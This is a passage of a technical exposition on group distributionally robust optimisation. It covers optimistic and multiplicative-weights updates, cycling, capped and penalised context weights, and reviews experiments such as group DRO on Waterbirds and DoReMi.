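Few people knew of Popov's result, and researchers in online learning rediscovered the same update around 2012. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, then applied it to generative adversarial networks, where a generator network produces fake data and a second network is trained to tell it from real data. In their simplest test, the generator only had to learn the mean of a distribution. Plain gradient steps cycled at every step size tested. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra updates for the second network all narrowed the cycle but didn't remove it, while optimistic updates converged.

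Results on real images were less consistent. Gidel and colleagues trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured image quality by the inception score (higher is better). On the first network, the Adam optimiser with simultaneous updates scored 6.05, an optimistic version of Adam scored 5.74, and extragradient scored 6.38. On the second, the scores were 7.51, 7.98 and 7.90, in the same order. Averaging the second network's parameters over training raised these scores to 7.68, 8.18 and 8.47, so averaging and looking ahead can work together. Both sides of this game are neural networks, so the scores are only indirect evidence about worst-context training.

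### Where optimistic updates can settle

Convergence is only useful if training ends at a good point. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, compared the stationary points where each method can settle when the objective is nonconvex. Under mild conditions and with small enough steps, plain updates can settle at every local min-max point, where neither side gains by a small move of its own, and at some other stationary points. Optimistic updates can settle at all of these points and at others.

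In one experiment, both methods started from 10,000 random points on a function with five stationary points, only one of which was a local min-max. Plain updates reached that point in 78% of runs, and optimistic updates in 35%. More than half of the optimistic runs ended at one of two other stationary points. In a ten-variable test, optimistic updates reached the local min-max point in 87% of runs, and plain updates in 79%.

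The extra stability can help worst-context training. In the modified straight-line problem that sends plain training into a van der Pol cycle, optimistic steps of $h=0.1$ add enough damping to outweigh the downward curvature near the best model, so the distance from the saddle point shrinks by about 0.8% a step. Below about $h=0.06$, the damping is too weak and the cycle remains. This is consistent with Hsieh and colleagues' theorem, which covers optimistic updates but assumes the steps shrink towards zero.

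### Optimistic multiplicative weights

For exponentiated weights, the optimistic update is

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\frac{\lambda_i\,e^{\gamma(2L_i(\theta_t)-L_i(\theta_{t-1}))}}{\sum_j\lambda_j\,e^{\gamma(2L_j(\theta_t)-L_j(\theta_{t-1}))}}.$$

This is *optimistic multiplicative weights*, which counts the latest loss twice in each context's running total.

Popov's proof doesn't carry over to exponentiated weights. The gradient version slows down only near a solution, but exponentiated weights also slow down whenever a weight is close to zero. In June 2026, Orabona proved that the last iterate still converges for any smooth convex-concave objective in which both sides choose probabilities and use the optimistic exponentiated update. The proof requires a constant step size below $1/(3L)$ and starting probabilities that are all above zero, but it allows multiple saddle points.

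The new part of the proof, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found, rules out a false stopping point where a context with zero weight has a larger loss than the contexts with positive weight. Near such a point, the first context's weight would grow by at least a fixed factor at every step, so it couldn't stay near zero. The theorem doesn't quite cover group DRO, where the model takes gradient steps instead of choosing probabilities. Like Popov's theorem, it gives no convergence rate.

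No general rate exists for the last iterate. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved that even with two options per side, optimistic multiplicative weights can be far from equilibrium after any given number of steps. In the language of contexts, their example has a model that mixes two fixed options, with a share $q$ of the first, and the losses are

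$$L_A=\tfrac12-\delta q,\qquad L_B=q,$$

where $\delta$ is small. Raising $q$ helps context A very slightly and harms context B a great deal. The best model has $q$ just below ½, and at the saddle point B's weight is only about $\delta$.

From equal weights and $q=\tfrac12$, training goes through three stages:

1. B has far more weight than it needs, so $q$ falls. Context A becomes the worse one and gains weight until B's weight is down to about $\delta$.
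2. The model starts to raise $q$ again, but the gain in A is so small that getting back to ½ takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\delta$. A remains the worse context throughout, so its lead in the running total keeps growing and B's weight keeps falling.
3. When $q$ passes the best value, B becomes the worst context, but its weight is now negligible. The model continues to raise $q$ for the sake of A, and B's loss climbs until the running total has reversed.

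The cycle then repeats, slowly getting smaller. With $\delta=0.01$ and a step size of 0.1, B's weight fell below $e^{-50}$, or about one in $5\times10^{21}$, and the simulation needed 1,000 digits of precision. In the limit of very small steps, the conserved quantity for continuous-time play implies that B's loss reaches about 0.92 in the first cycle. The lowest achievable worst loss is 0.495, and a model that kept $q=0$ would have 0.5.

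Optimism barely speeds up recovery for a context that has had almost no weight for a long time. Counting the latest loss twice advances the running total by only one update. In the earlier example of a weight of one in a million, it would save one of about 69 updates. At a weight of $e^{-50}$, with a step size of 0.1 and a loss difference of ½, recovery would take about 1,000 updates. In safety training, the model's behavior on a topic it had handled well for most of the run could therefore get much worse before the topic regained much weight.

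Cai and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of *forgetfulness*, and they prove the same result for several other methods based on running totals. Optimistic gradient steps on the weights avoid this problem. When clipping sets a weight to zero, the method doesn't record how far below zero the weight would have gone, so the weight can rise as soon as that context becomes the worst. The duality gap of the last iterate then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, with a constant that depends on the number of contexts and the size of the losses. Shrinking the step size probably wouldn't fix the exponentiated version. In Cai and colleagues' simulations with adaptive steps, the cycles were smaller but each took longer.

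### Why progress stops near the boundary

Lazarsfeld and colleagues explained the slowness in May 2026. They measure distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals the conserved quantity of continuous-time play up to a constant. For games with a unique interior equilibrium and small enough steps, they prove that one optimistic step of size $\eta$ reduces this distance by an amount between

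$$\tfrac1{20}\,\eta^2V\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac54\,\eta^2V,$$

where $V$ adds up, over the two sides, the variance of the payoffs of a side's options under its current probabilities. For the weight side, this is the variance of the context losses under the current weights. Almost the same variance appears in Cheung's result on the plain update, where it determines how fast play drifts outwards.

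If two contexts have equal weights and losses that differ by 1, the variance is 0.25. If one of them has a weight of one in a million, the variance is only about 0.000001, even though the losses still differ by 1. The model side doesn't help either in the example above, because the model's two options differ by only $\delta$ when nearly all the weight is on A.

The resulting rate is geometric, but the number of steps can grow like $e^{c/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is now the smallest probability at equilibrium and $c$ depends on the starting point. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also constructed games in which the number of steps grows at least as fast as $e^{1/\delta}$. Halving $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies this lower bound by about 22,000.

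This is less alarming if losses matter more than the exact weights. They prove that, for games with two options per side and equal starting probabilities, at least one of the first $T$ iterates has a duality gap of roughly $1/\sqrt T$ or less. A good model therefore appears during the run even if the last one is bad. A developer could save checkpoints, measure the worst loss of each on fresh data and keep the best, though nobody has proved this guarantee for larger games.

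*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, October 2026) extended the geometric rate to a wider class that includes every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. The equilibrium no longer has to be unique, which matters when two contexts are so similar that many ways of dividing weight between them work equally well. But some equilibrium must give every context positive weight, which rules out many lists that include easy contexts. The constants in the rate also depend on the game, so convergence can still be extremely slow.

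### Noisy gradients

An optimistic update relies on the difference between two successive gradients, which is small and easily lost in noise. In the straight-line problem at $h=0.1$ and a distance of 0.2 from the saddle point, the gradient changes by about 0.08 from one step to the next. If each side's gradient has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the difference has a typical size of 0.2.

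The run then stops converging and hovers around the saddle point, at a typical distance of 0.08 if we ignore the bounds. Smaller steps hardly help, because damping and accumulated noise both scale with $h^2$. As $h$ goes to zero, the typical distance falls only to 0.07. In ordinary training, by contrast, lowering the step size reduces the effect of noise. In the curved problem, the damping from curvature scales with $h$, so smaller steps do reduce the distance.

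The direct remedy is larger batches, but noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, so halving the distance takes batches four times as large. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues found in a simple test that optimistic updates remained stable with gradients from small samples if the batches were reasonably large.

Another option is to use a small coefficient for the current gradient and a larger one for the change in the gradient. In the straight-line problem with the same noise, coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1 reduce the typical distance to about 0.02. The larger coefficient preserves much of the damping, and most of the extra noise it adds at one step cancels at the next. Mokhtari and colleagues prove convergence for a range of such coefficient pairs, but only for bilinear objectives and exact gradients.

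Averaging helps here too. For convex-concave problems with bounds on both sides, Gidel and colleagues prove bounds on the error of the averaged iterates. The part due to noise is at most $\tfrac{13}{2}\eta\sigma^2$ for optimistic steps and $\tfrac72\eta\sigma^2$ for extragradient, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Both shrink with the step size $\eta$. For plain steps the corresponding term is $\tfrac12\eta(M^2+\sigma^2)$, where $M$ bounds the typical size of the gradient. If $M$ is ten times $\sigma$, this term is about eight times the optimistic one.

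Guarantees for the last iterate under noise are much weaker. In their 2025 paper on turning averages into last iterates, Cai and colleagues cite a best known rate of about $T^{-1/7}$ for two-player zero-sum games. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 would take $10^{14}$ steps at that rate.

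## Sparse, capped and penalised weights

Averaging and optimistic updates let the losses set the context weights freely, while another family of methods restricts the weights. Papers on these methods often call the weights "sparse", which can mean either that only a few contexts need any weight at the optimum or that the algorithm is designed to weight only a few contexts at each step.

### How many contexts matter at the optimum

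Suppose the losses are convex and the model has $d$ parameters, each restricted to a bounded range. Then there is an optimal set of weights in which at most $d+1$ contexts have nonzero weight, however many contexts there are. This follows from Helly's theorem: if every $d+1$ sets in a finite collection of convex sets in $d$ dimensions share a point, then all the sets share a point.

Let $L^*$ be the lowest achievable worst loss. For each context, take the set of models whose loss there is below $L^*$. These sets are convex, and no model belongs to all of them, because its worst loss would then be below $L^*$. By Helly's theorem, some $d+1$ of the sets have no model in common. Every model therefore has a loss of at least $L^*$ on one of those $d+1$ contexts, so the other contexts can have zero weight. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg*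 (2017) describes this use of Helly's theorem to find redundant constraints.

Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Data Selection for ERMs*. For any weighted average of strictly convex losses, some weighted average of at most $d+1$ of those losses has the same minimiser and a minimum that is no higher.

With one parameter, two contexts are enough, one that pulls $x$ up and one that pulls it down. But not every set of optimal weights is sparse. Suppose we add a context C with loss $1+x/2$ to the straight-line problem. Equal weights on A and B are still optimal, but so are weights of a third on A and two thirds on C, and so is any mixture of the two.

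The bound is of little use for a large network. With 8 billion parameters, it allows 8 billion and one contexts, more than any developer would use. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) points out that the bound also depends on convexity. Suppose a model has a single parameter and there are 20 contexts, each with a loss of 1 on its own twentieth of the parameter's range and 0 elsewhere. Every model fails in one context, but dropping any context would allow a perfect model, so all 20 matter.

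The bound is more useful when a developer tunes only a few numbers. An ensemble that averages the predictions of five fixed networks has four free mixing proportions, and cross-entropy is convex in them, so at most five contexts matter. Even then, the bound doesn't rule out cycling, since the straight-line problem satisfies it and still rotates.

### A gap between hard and easy contexts

In *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán define sparsity by the losses instead of the weights. A problem is $(\Delta,\beta)$-sparse if, at every model, there is a set of at most $\beta$ contexts whose losses are all at least $\Delta$ (written $\lambda$ in the paper) above those of the other contexts. For example, the straight-line problem with any number of added contexts, each with a constant loss of ½, is $(\tfrac13,2)$-sparse. Near $x=0$, the losses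 of A and B are both well above the rest, and further out one of them is well above all the others.

Earlier methods need about $(G^2D^2+m)/\varepsilon^2$ training examples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst loss, where $G$ bounds the gradients and $D$ the size of the parameters. Ignoring logarithms, Nguyen and colleagues reduce this to

$$\frac{md}{\Delta^2}+\frac{G^2D^2+\beta}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

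With 1,000 contexts, $\beta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the part of the second term that depends on the number of contexts falls from 10 million to 100,000. A lower bound shows that the second term is close to the best possible. The first term is the number of examples needed to learn, once, how to recognise the hard contexts for any model. With 8 billion parameters and a gap of 0.1, it would be 800 trillion examples. There is also a proven version in which the number of examples doesn't grow with $d$.

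At each round, the algorithm ranks the contexts by estimated loss and cuts the list at the first large gap. Contexts below the cut get zero weight, and those above it get exponentiated weights. A context's running total changes only while it is above the cut, so a long easy period doesn't leave it with a near-zero weight when it returns. This should help with the slow recovery described in the previous section. Contexts above the cut can still rotate, and the theorem covers only the averaged model.

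One of their tests used census records of 48,842 people in ten groups, with a linear classifier that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The algorithm soon found sets of at most three hard groups. It got within 0.00004 of the lowest possible worst-group loss using well under 400,000 samples, while a standard method still had trouble getting that close after nearly a million. More than 60% of the algorithm's samples came from a group of 186 people.

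However, the gap settled at only about 0.002, and the experiment checked for gaps only at the models training visited. The theorem requires a gap at every model, including very bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues would like to require a gap only near the best model, but this seems to depend on the last iterate converging in noisy games, which they described as an open problem in 2024.

### One context, the worst few, or the worst fraction

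An unrestricted weight player would also choose sparse weights. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes that the weight player's linear problem has a solution with all the weight on one context. When two contexts are nearly tied, a tiny change in the model can move all the weight from one to the other.

*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) treats several gentler rules as limits on the allowed weights. Capping each weight at $1/k$ makes the objective the average of the $k$ largest losses, and capping it at $1/(pm)$ makes the objective the average loss over the worst fraction $p$ of the $m$ contexts. When every training example is its own context, this second average is the *conditional value at risk*, a measure borrowed from finance. The paper also allows weights that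 decline with a context's rank. Its convergence bounds apply to the averaged model.

Whether such rules cycle depends mainly on whether they use past losses. If the losses are convex, a rule that uses only the current losses and takes small steps can chatter but can't rotate, and the same is true of the worst-context step. Averaging the worst $k$ contexts also reduces the chatter, because replacing one of them changes the gradient by only $1/k$ as much as it would if the model trained on a single context.

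Suppose the rule puts all the weight on the context with the largest *running total* of losses. In the straight-line problem, a run with small steps that starts from $x=0.2$ swings between about −0.2 and 0.2, and each cycle is somewhat wider than the last. These weights are as sparse as those of the worst-context step, which settles near zero in the same problem.

Capping the weights shrinks every kind of cycle in the toy problems but removes none of them. The table gives the highest worst loss in each cycle, with $h=0.1$ for the rotation and the chatter.

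| Largest weight allowed | Rotation (straight-line problem) | Retraining loop (curved problem) | Chatter (curved problem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 4 | 1.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.29 | 2.25 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.44 | 1.05 |

Here "retraining" means minimising the weighted loss with as much weight as the cap allows on the worst context.

A cap leaves the best model optimal as long as some optimal weights satisfy it. In the toy problems those weights are equal, so any cap above ½ is harmless. If no optimal weights satisfy the cap, the answer changes. Soma and colleagues see this as an advantage when a few outlier groups would otherwise dominate training, but it can be a serious drawback for safety. With 20 contexts and a cap of 0.2, one context where the model always fails counts no more than five contexts where it fails a fifth of the time.

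Weighting several contexts can also protect against noise. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) chooses between trained models by scoring each one on several of its worst groups, with more weight on the worse ones, because the worst group in the validation data may not resemble the worst group in the test data.

### Floors and speed limits

A floor stops any context's weight from falling below some value $f$. The largest weighted loss is then

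$$(1-mf)\,\max_i L_i+mf\cdot\frac1m\sum_i L_i,$$

a mixture of the worst loss and the average. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) proposes the same kind of mixture for training language models on human preferences, because minimising the worst loss alone can make the average much worse. With 20 contexts, a floor of 0.01 puts 20% of the objective on the average.

A floor on the weights speeds up recovery, but only if the program resets a context's running total when its weight reaches the floor. In the earlier example with $\gamma=0.1$ and a loss difference of 2, a context whose weight had fallen to one in a million took 69 updates to regain half of the total weight. From a floor of 0.01 it would take 23. If the program just mixes the exponentiated weights with equal ones at the end, the running total keeps falling and recovery is almost as slow as without a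 floor.

Other methods limit how fast the weights move. The simplest is a small $\gamma$, which can stop the circling only if the model's loss is curved. Smoothing the losses before updating the weights is riskier because it makes the weights respond even later. In the straight-line problem at $h=0.01$, an average delay of ten steps makes the spiral grow by about 0.2% a step instead of 0.02%.

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) combine several of these devices in *STaR-DRO*. They smooth each group's loss, use an update that can set weights to exactly zero, and then convert the weights into multipliers that can raise a group's influence up to a limit but never lower it below normal. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians, using nine types of communication as groups. The average validation loss across groups was 14.8%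 lower than with standard group DRO and 21.3% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. STaR-DRO differs from standard group DRO in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to sparsity alone. Lower losses don't establish that the weights settled.

### A penalty on extreme weights

Unlike a cap or a speed limit, a penalty can make the last iterate converge. In the straight-line problem, subtract $vu^2$ from the objective, where $u=\lambda-\tfrac12$ as before. The weight player now maximises $1-2ux-vu^2$, so it loses something by moving away from equal weights. Simultaneous steps become

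$$x_{t+1}=x_t+2hu_t,\qquad u_{t+1}=(1-2hv)\,u_t-2hx_t.$$

For $v$ below 2, the quantity $E=x^2+u^2+vxu$ is a tilted version of the squared distance from the saddle point, and substituting the update gives

$$E_{t+1}=(1-2hv+4h^2)\,E_t.$$

The $4h^2$ is the outward drift from before, and the penalty contributes $-2hv$. So training converges exactly when $v$ exceeds $2h$.

| Penalty $v$, with $h=0.1$ | Average change in distance per step |
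|---|---|
| 0 | grows 2.0% |
| 0.1 | grows 1.0% |
| 0.2 | none |
| 0.5 | shrinks 3.0% |
| 1 | shrinks 8.3% |

If the weights respond to the model's new value, the factor is $1-2hv$, and any positive penalty is enough when the steps are small.

Because of the factor $1-2hv$ in the weight update, the penalty also makes the influence of old losses fade. At $h=0.1$ and $v=0.5$, this influence halves about every seven steps. For exponentiated weights, the natural penalty is $\nu$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. It multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between two weights by $1-\gamma\nu$ before each update. If training starts from equal weights, this logarithm can therefore never exceed the largest loss difference divided by $\nu$. With two contexts, a loss difference of at most 2 and $\nu=0.5$, neither weight can fall below 1.8%. With $\nu=0.05$, a weight could still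 fall to about $e^{-40}$, so a weak penalty doesn't provide a useful lower bound.

The drawback is that training now converges to a compromise between the worst case and the average. This doesn't show up in the toy problems because their contexts are mirror images. Suppose instead that the losses are $(x-1)^2$ in A and $4(x+1)^2$ in B, the uneven pair from the section on averaging.

| Restriction | Weight on A | Model $x$ | Worst loss |
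|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | −0.333 | 1.78 |
| Penalty, $v=0.2$ | 0.663 | −0.342 | 1.80 |
| Penalty, $v=1$ | 0.647 | −0.371 | 1.88 |
| Cap of 0.6 | 0.600 | −0.455 | 2.12 |
| Penalty, $v=5$ | 0.597 | −0.460 | 2.13 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | −0.600 | 2.56 |

With the divergence penalty, the weights have a closed form for any given model, and the objective becomes

$$\nu\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_i e^{L_i/\nu}\Big).$$

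This lies between the average loss and the worst loss. Carmon and Hausler use almost the same function to smooth the maximum, and their error bound implies that the penalty raises the final worst loss by at most $\nu\log m$. With 10 contexts, keeping this bound below 0.01 requires a $\nu$ of about 0.0043 or less. That is close to a penalty of $v=0.0087$ in the straight-line problem, where the distance would take about 73,000 steps to halve even with the best step size.

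Phasing out the penalty can avoid a lasting compromise. In the straight-line problem, training still converges when $v$ stays at $4h$ while $h$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, and the penalty disappears in the limit.

### Convergence theorems for penalised weights

Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, add the divergence penalty to stop the weights from collapsing onto a single group. They combine it with optimistic updates and a penalty of the same strength $\tau$ on the squared size of the model's parameters. For smooth convex losses and exact gradients, they prove that the last model and weights converge geometrically to the solution of the penalised problem. The number of steps grows like $1/\tau$, compared with $1/v^2$ for plain steps in the straight-line problem, so optimistic updates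 help most when the penalty is small.

Their practical optimiser, ALSO, computes gradients from small batches and updates the model with Adam. They prove convergence for smooth non-convex losses too, but general results for non-convex problems usually guarantee only a stationary point, which can be a poor model.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more about a much smaller model, a single neuron that applies a fixed function such as ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron's squared loss is non-convex, and the training labels may be arbitrarily wrong. The penalty is $\nu$ times the Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared divergence of the group weights from equal weights, and $\nu$ may be zero.

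Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Extrapolate the group weights by adding a multiple of their latest change.
2. Update the neuron with the extrapolated weights, some of which may be negative.
3. Update the group weights using the new neuron's losses, with the penalty included.

As with the optimistic weights in the previous section, this takes almost no extra memory.

The theorem covers the last iterate. Let $w_*$ be the best neuron for the penalised objective and $\mathrm{OPT}$ its loss in its worst group. The final neuron $w$ satisfies

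$$\lVert w-w_*\rVert^2\le C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the number of groups or inputs. The number of iterations grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\sqrt\nu$ with a penalty and like $\sqrt m/\varepsilon$ without one. For 10 groups, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\nu=0.1$, this is about 15 iterations instead of 316, ignoring constants.

So in this problem the penalty speeds up convergence but isn't necessary for it. The proof assumes that the inputs in every group are spread out in all directions and rarely extreme. Each group's loss then pulls the neuron towards $w_*$, up to an error that depends on $\mathrm{OPT}$, much as curvature does in the curved problem.

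The accuracy guarantee is weak. It bounds the final loss, under the group weights that are worst for $w_*$, by a multiple of $\mathrm{OPT}$ plus a term in $\varepsilon$. Even if all the constants describing the data were 1, this multiple would be over 19,000. Cao and colleagues didn't try to optimise it and expect that it can be improved, but no polynomial-time method can avoid some multiple above 1, even with one group. The penalty also affects the benchmark, because a larger $\nu$ makes $w_*$ more of a compromise and so can raise $\mathrm{OPT}$. Nobody has extended the theorem to deep networks, although Cao and colleagues tried their weight update in language-model pre-training, which the next section covers.

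## Controlled experiments with fixed groups

Cycling should be easiest to spot in experiments where every training example has a known group, the groups never change, and the training rule is group DRO or something close to it. Researchers ran several such experiments between 2019 and 2023, and a smaller one in 2026. Most of these researchers wanted to know how well the final model did on its worst group, so they reported final scores and said little about what happened during training.

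### An unstable rule for weighting topics

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained a small language model on restaurant reviews mixed with news, then tested it on reviews alone. They measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With ordinary training on reviews only, the model's perplexity was 32, and it rose to 43 when reviews made up only 10% of the training data.

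The method sorts the sentences into ten topics and tracks each topic's average loss over the whole run, minus an estimate of how hard the topic is to predict. At each step, it gives the topics with the highest averages as much weight as a cap allows. In most of the hard cases, the cap was five times the topic's share of the data.

This is very close to a rule from the previous section, which puts all the weight on the context with the largest running total and cycles indefinitely in the straight-line problem. Oren and colleagues found that their method could be unstable when the cap was loose. They then kept the cap at or below five times a topic's share, gave every topic at least a tenth of its share, and replaced the whole-run average with a moving average that discounts old losses. They report that with these changes, training "reliably converges to similar validation losses".

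They blamed the instability on the gradients, not on cycling, and don't report testing the three changes separately. In the toy problem, though, forgetting old losses is enough by itself to reduce the rotation to chatter. Suppose the model starts at $x=0.2$ and takes steps of 0.01 on whichever context has the higher average loss. With whole-run averages, $x$ keeps swinging between about −0.2 and 0.2. With a moving average that gives the latest loss a weight of 10%, $x$ turns back at about −0.08, then at 0.05, −0.04 and 0.03, and after about 60 steps it stays within 0.02 of zero.

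When reviews made up 10% of the training data, the final model's perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training. This reversed about half of the increase caused by the news data. Its perplexity was also about 4 points lower on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Without the correction for difficulty, training focused almost entirely on news.

### Overfitting was the main failure

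Sagawa and colleagues replaced this rule with the exponentiated update and tested it on three classification tasks. Each task has a shortcut that works for most training examples but fails in some groups. In Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a network can do well by using the background.

| Dataset | Network | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
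| Waterbirds | ResNet50 | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | ResNet50 | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 sentence pairs with a negation where the second follows from the first |

With ordinary settings, average training and group DRO both overfitted on all three tasks, and group DRO clearly helped on only one. Group DRO did far better when training stopped early, after one pass through the data for the image networks and three for BERT.

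| Worst-group test accuracy | Average training, ordinary settings | Group DRO, ordinary settings | Average training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Cycling can't explain the poor results with ordinary settings, because once the loss is close to zero in every group, the gradients are tiny and the weights barely move. The strong penalty on parameter size that worked on CelebA also raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%, but it didn't help on MultiNLI.

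Even then, small groups generalised worse than large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, but by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

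### What the published curves can show

The regularised runs are the ones to check for cycling, because the groups still compete in them. The early-stopped runs are too short to show much. One pass through Waterbirds in batches of 128 is only 38 updates, about one lap in the straight-line problem at $h=0.1$. Sagawa and colleagues note that in such runs "the group losses have not converged to a stable value".

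The runs with a strong penalty are more informative. The paper plots each group's training and validation accuracy over time, reports no cycling, and says the algorithm behaves well on these networks. However, it doesn't plot the group weights or the losses. Accuracy is a coarse substitute, since a loss can swing considerably before many predictions change, and in a group of 56 one photograph changes accuracy by 1.8 points. The curves are therefore some evidence against large, slow rotation, but almost none against small or fast rotation.

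Final accuracy is even less informative because, for their main comparison with fixed weights, the researchers kept the network from whichever pass through the data had the best worst-group validation accuracy. This is sensible practice, but it would also pick out the best moment of a cycle. In the alternating version of the straight-line problem, the model circles forever at a distance of about 0.2. A checkpoint from a random moment has an average worst loss of 1.13, but the best of ten random checkpoints typically has about 1.02, which on its own would suggest that training had settled.

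The convergence theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it covers averaged models and convex losses, not individual checkpoints of neural networks trained with momentum. For $m$ groups and $T$ steps of one example each, the theorem bounds the average model's expected excess in worst loss by

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. Even if all three were 1, the bound after one pass through Waterbirds would be 0.56, more than half of the largest possible loss.

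If the reported errors are independent, group DRO's lead over fixed inverse-size weights in that comparison is about six standard errors on MultiNLI, two on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA. Only the MultiNLI lead is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Later work has made fixed weights look more attractive. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, describe two simple methods as strong baselines: weighting groups by how often they should occur, and discarding examples from large groups. They also show that the usual weights are often too extreme, because leaning heavily on a few rare examples makes the model depend on the quirks of those examples. In their linear-regression example, if a group makes up a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training data and $p_{\text{te}}$ of the test data, its best weight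 is approximately

$$\frac{p_{\text{te}}+\eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ grows with the noise and the number of features, and shrinks as the dataset grows. Take a group that makes up 10% of the training data and half of the test data. With 1,000 examples, 100 features, and noise with the same variance as the squared gap between the groups, $\eta$ is about 1.1 and the best weight is 0.29 instead of 0.5.

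Holstege and colleagues choose the weights by their effect on held-out data and retrain only the last layer of each network, which improved several existing methods. Retraining only the last layer also makes the theory more relevant, because the usual cross-entropy loss is convex in that layer's parameters, so guarantees for averaged models can apply.

### Averaging the weights in DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO for a different purpose, which is to decide how much web text, code, books and so on to include in a language model's training data. It runs group DRO on a small model, discards that model, and uses the weights group DRO gave each source to set the data mix for a large one.

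They first train a small reference model in the usual way. They then train a second model of the same size, the *proxy*, on batches that sample every source of text equally. At each step they do the following:

1. Measure how far the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's loss in each source, counting tokens where the proxy does better as zero.
2. Multiply each source's weight by the exponential of this excess loss and rescale.
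3. Mix in 0.1% of equal weights, which acts as a floor.
4. Update the proxy on the weighted loss.

The final data mix uses the weights averaged over all steps. Xie and colleagues took this from the earlier theory that Sagawa and colleagues used for their theorem, where only averages have a guarantee. In a blog post also called *DoReMi*, Xie (2023) explains more intuitively that the average summarises how important each source was throughout training. Neither explanation mentions cycling, though averaging would help with it.

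The researchers used the method with 280-million-parameter models to choose weights for the 22 sources in The Pile, a public dataset, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new mix. On five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, it reached the average accuracy of a model trained on the standard mix in 2.6 times fewer steps and finished 6.5 percentage points ahead. Its loss was lower on all 22 sources, and the highest loss on any source fell from 1.71 to 1.46.

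The proxies themselves did much worse. For four model sizes, Xie and colleagues compared the proxy at the end of its group DRO run with a new model of the same size trained on the averaged weights:

| Highest loss in any source | Standard mix | Group DRO proxy | New model, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million parameters | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
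| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

At 510 million parameters and above, the proxy was worse than ordinary training on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the proxy and the new model use the weights differently. The proxy trains on equal amounts of each source and multiplies the losses by the weights, whereas the new model trains on more text from the sources with higher weights. In the 280-million-parameter run, one source of web text got 61% of the weight, but it supplied only about 23 of the 512 examples in each of the proxy's batches, compared with about 310 for the new model. The proxy might also do worse if the last iterate were stuck in a cycle while the average was good, but the difference in weighting is a simpler explanation.

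The unevenness of the averaged weights probably doesn't fully explain why the 1-billion-parameter proxy did worse than the 280-million one. A standard way to measure how uneven weights reduce precision is to count the equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. At the averaged weights, this is about 140 per batch for the larger proxy and 60 for the smaller, so the larger one should have been affected less. The weights at any one moment may have been far more uneven than their average, and rotation is one of several possible causes.

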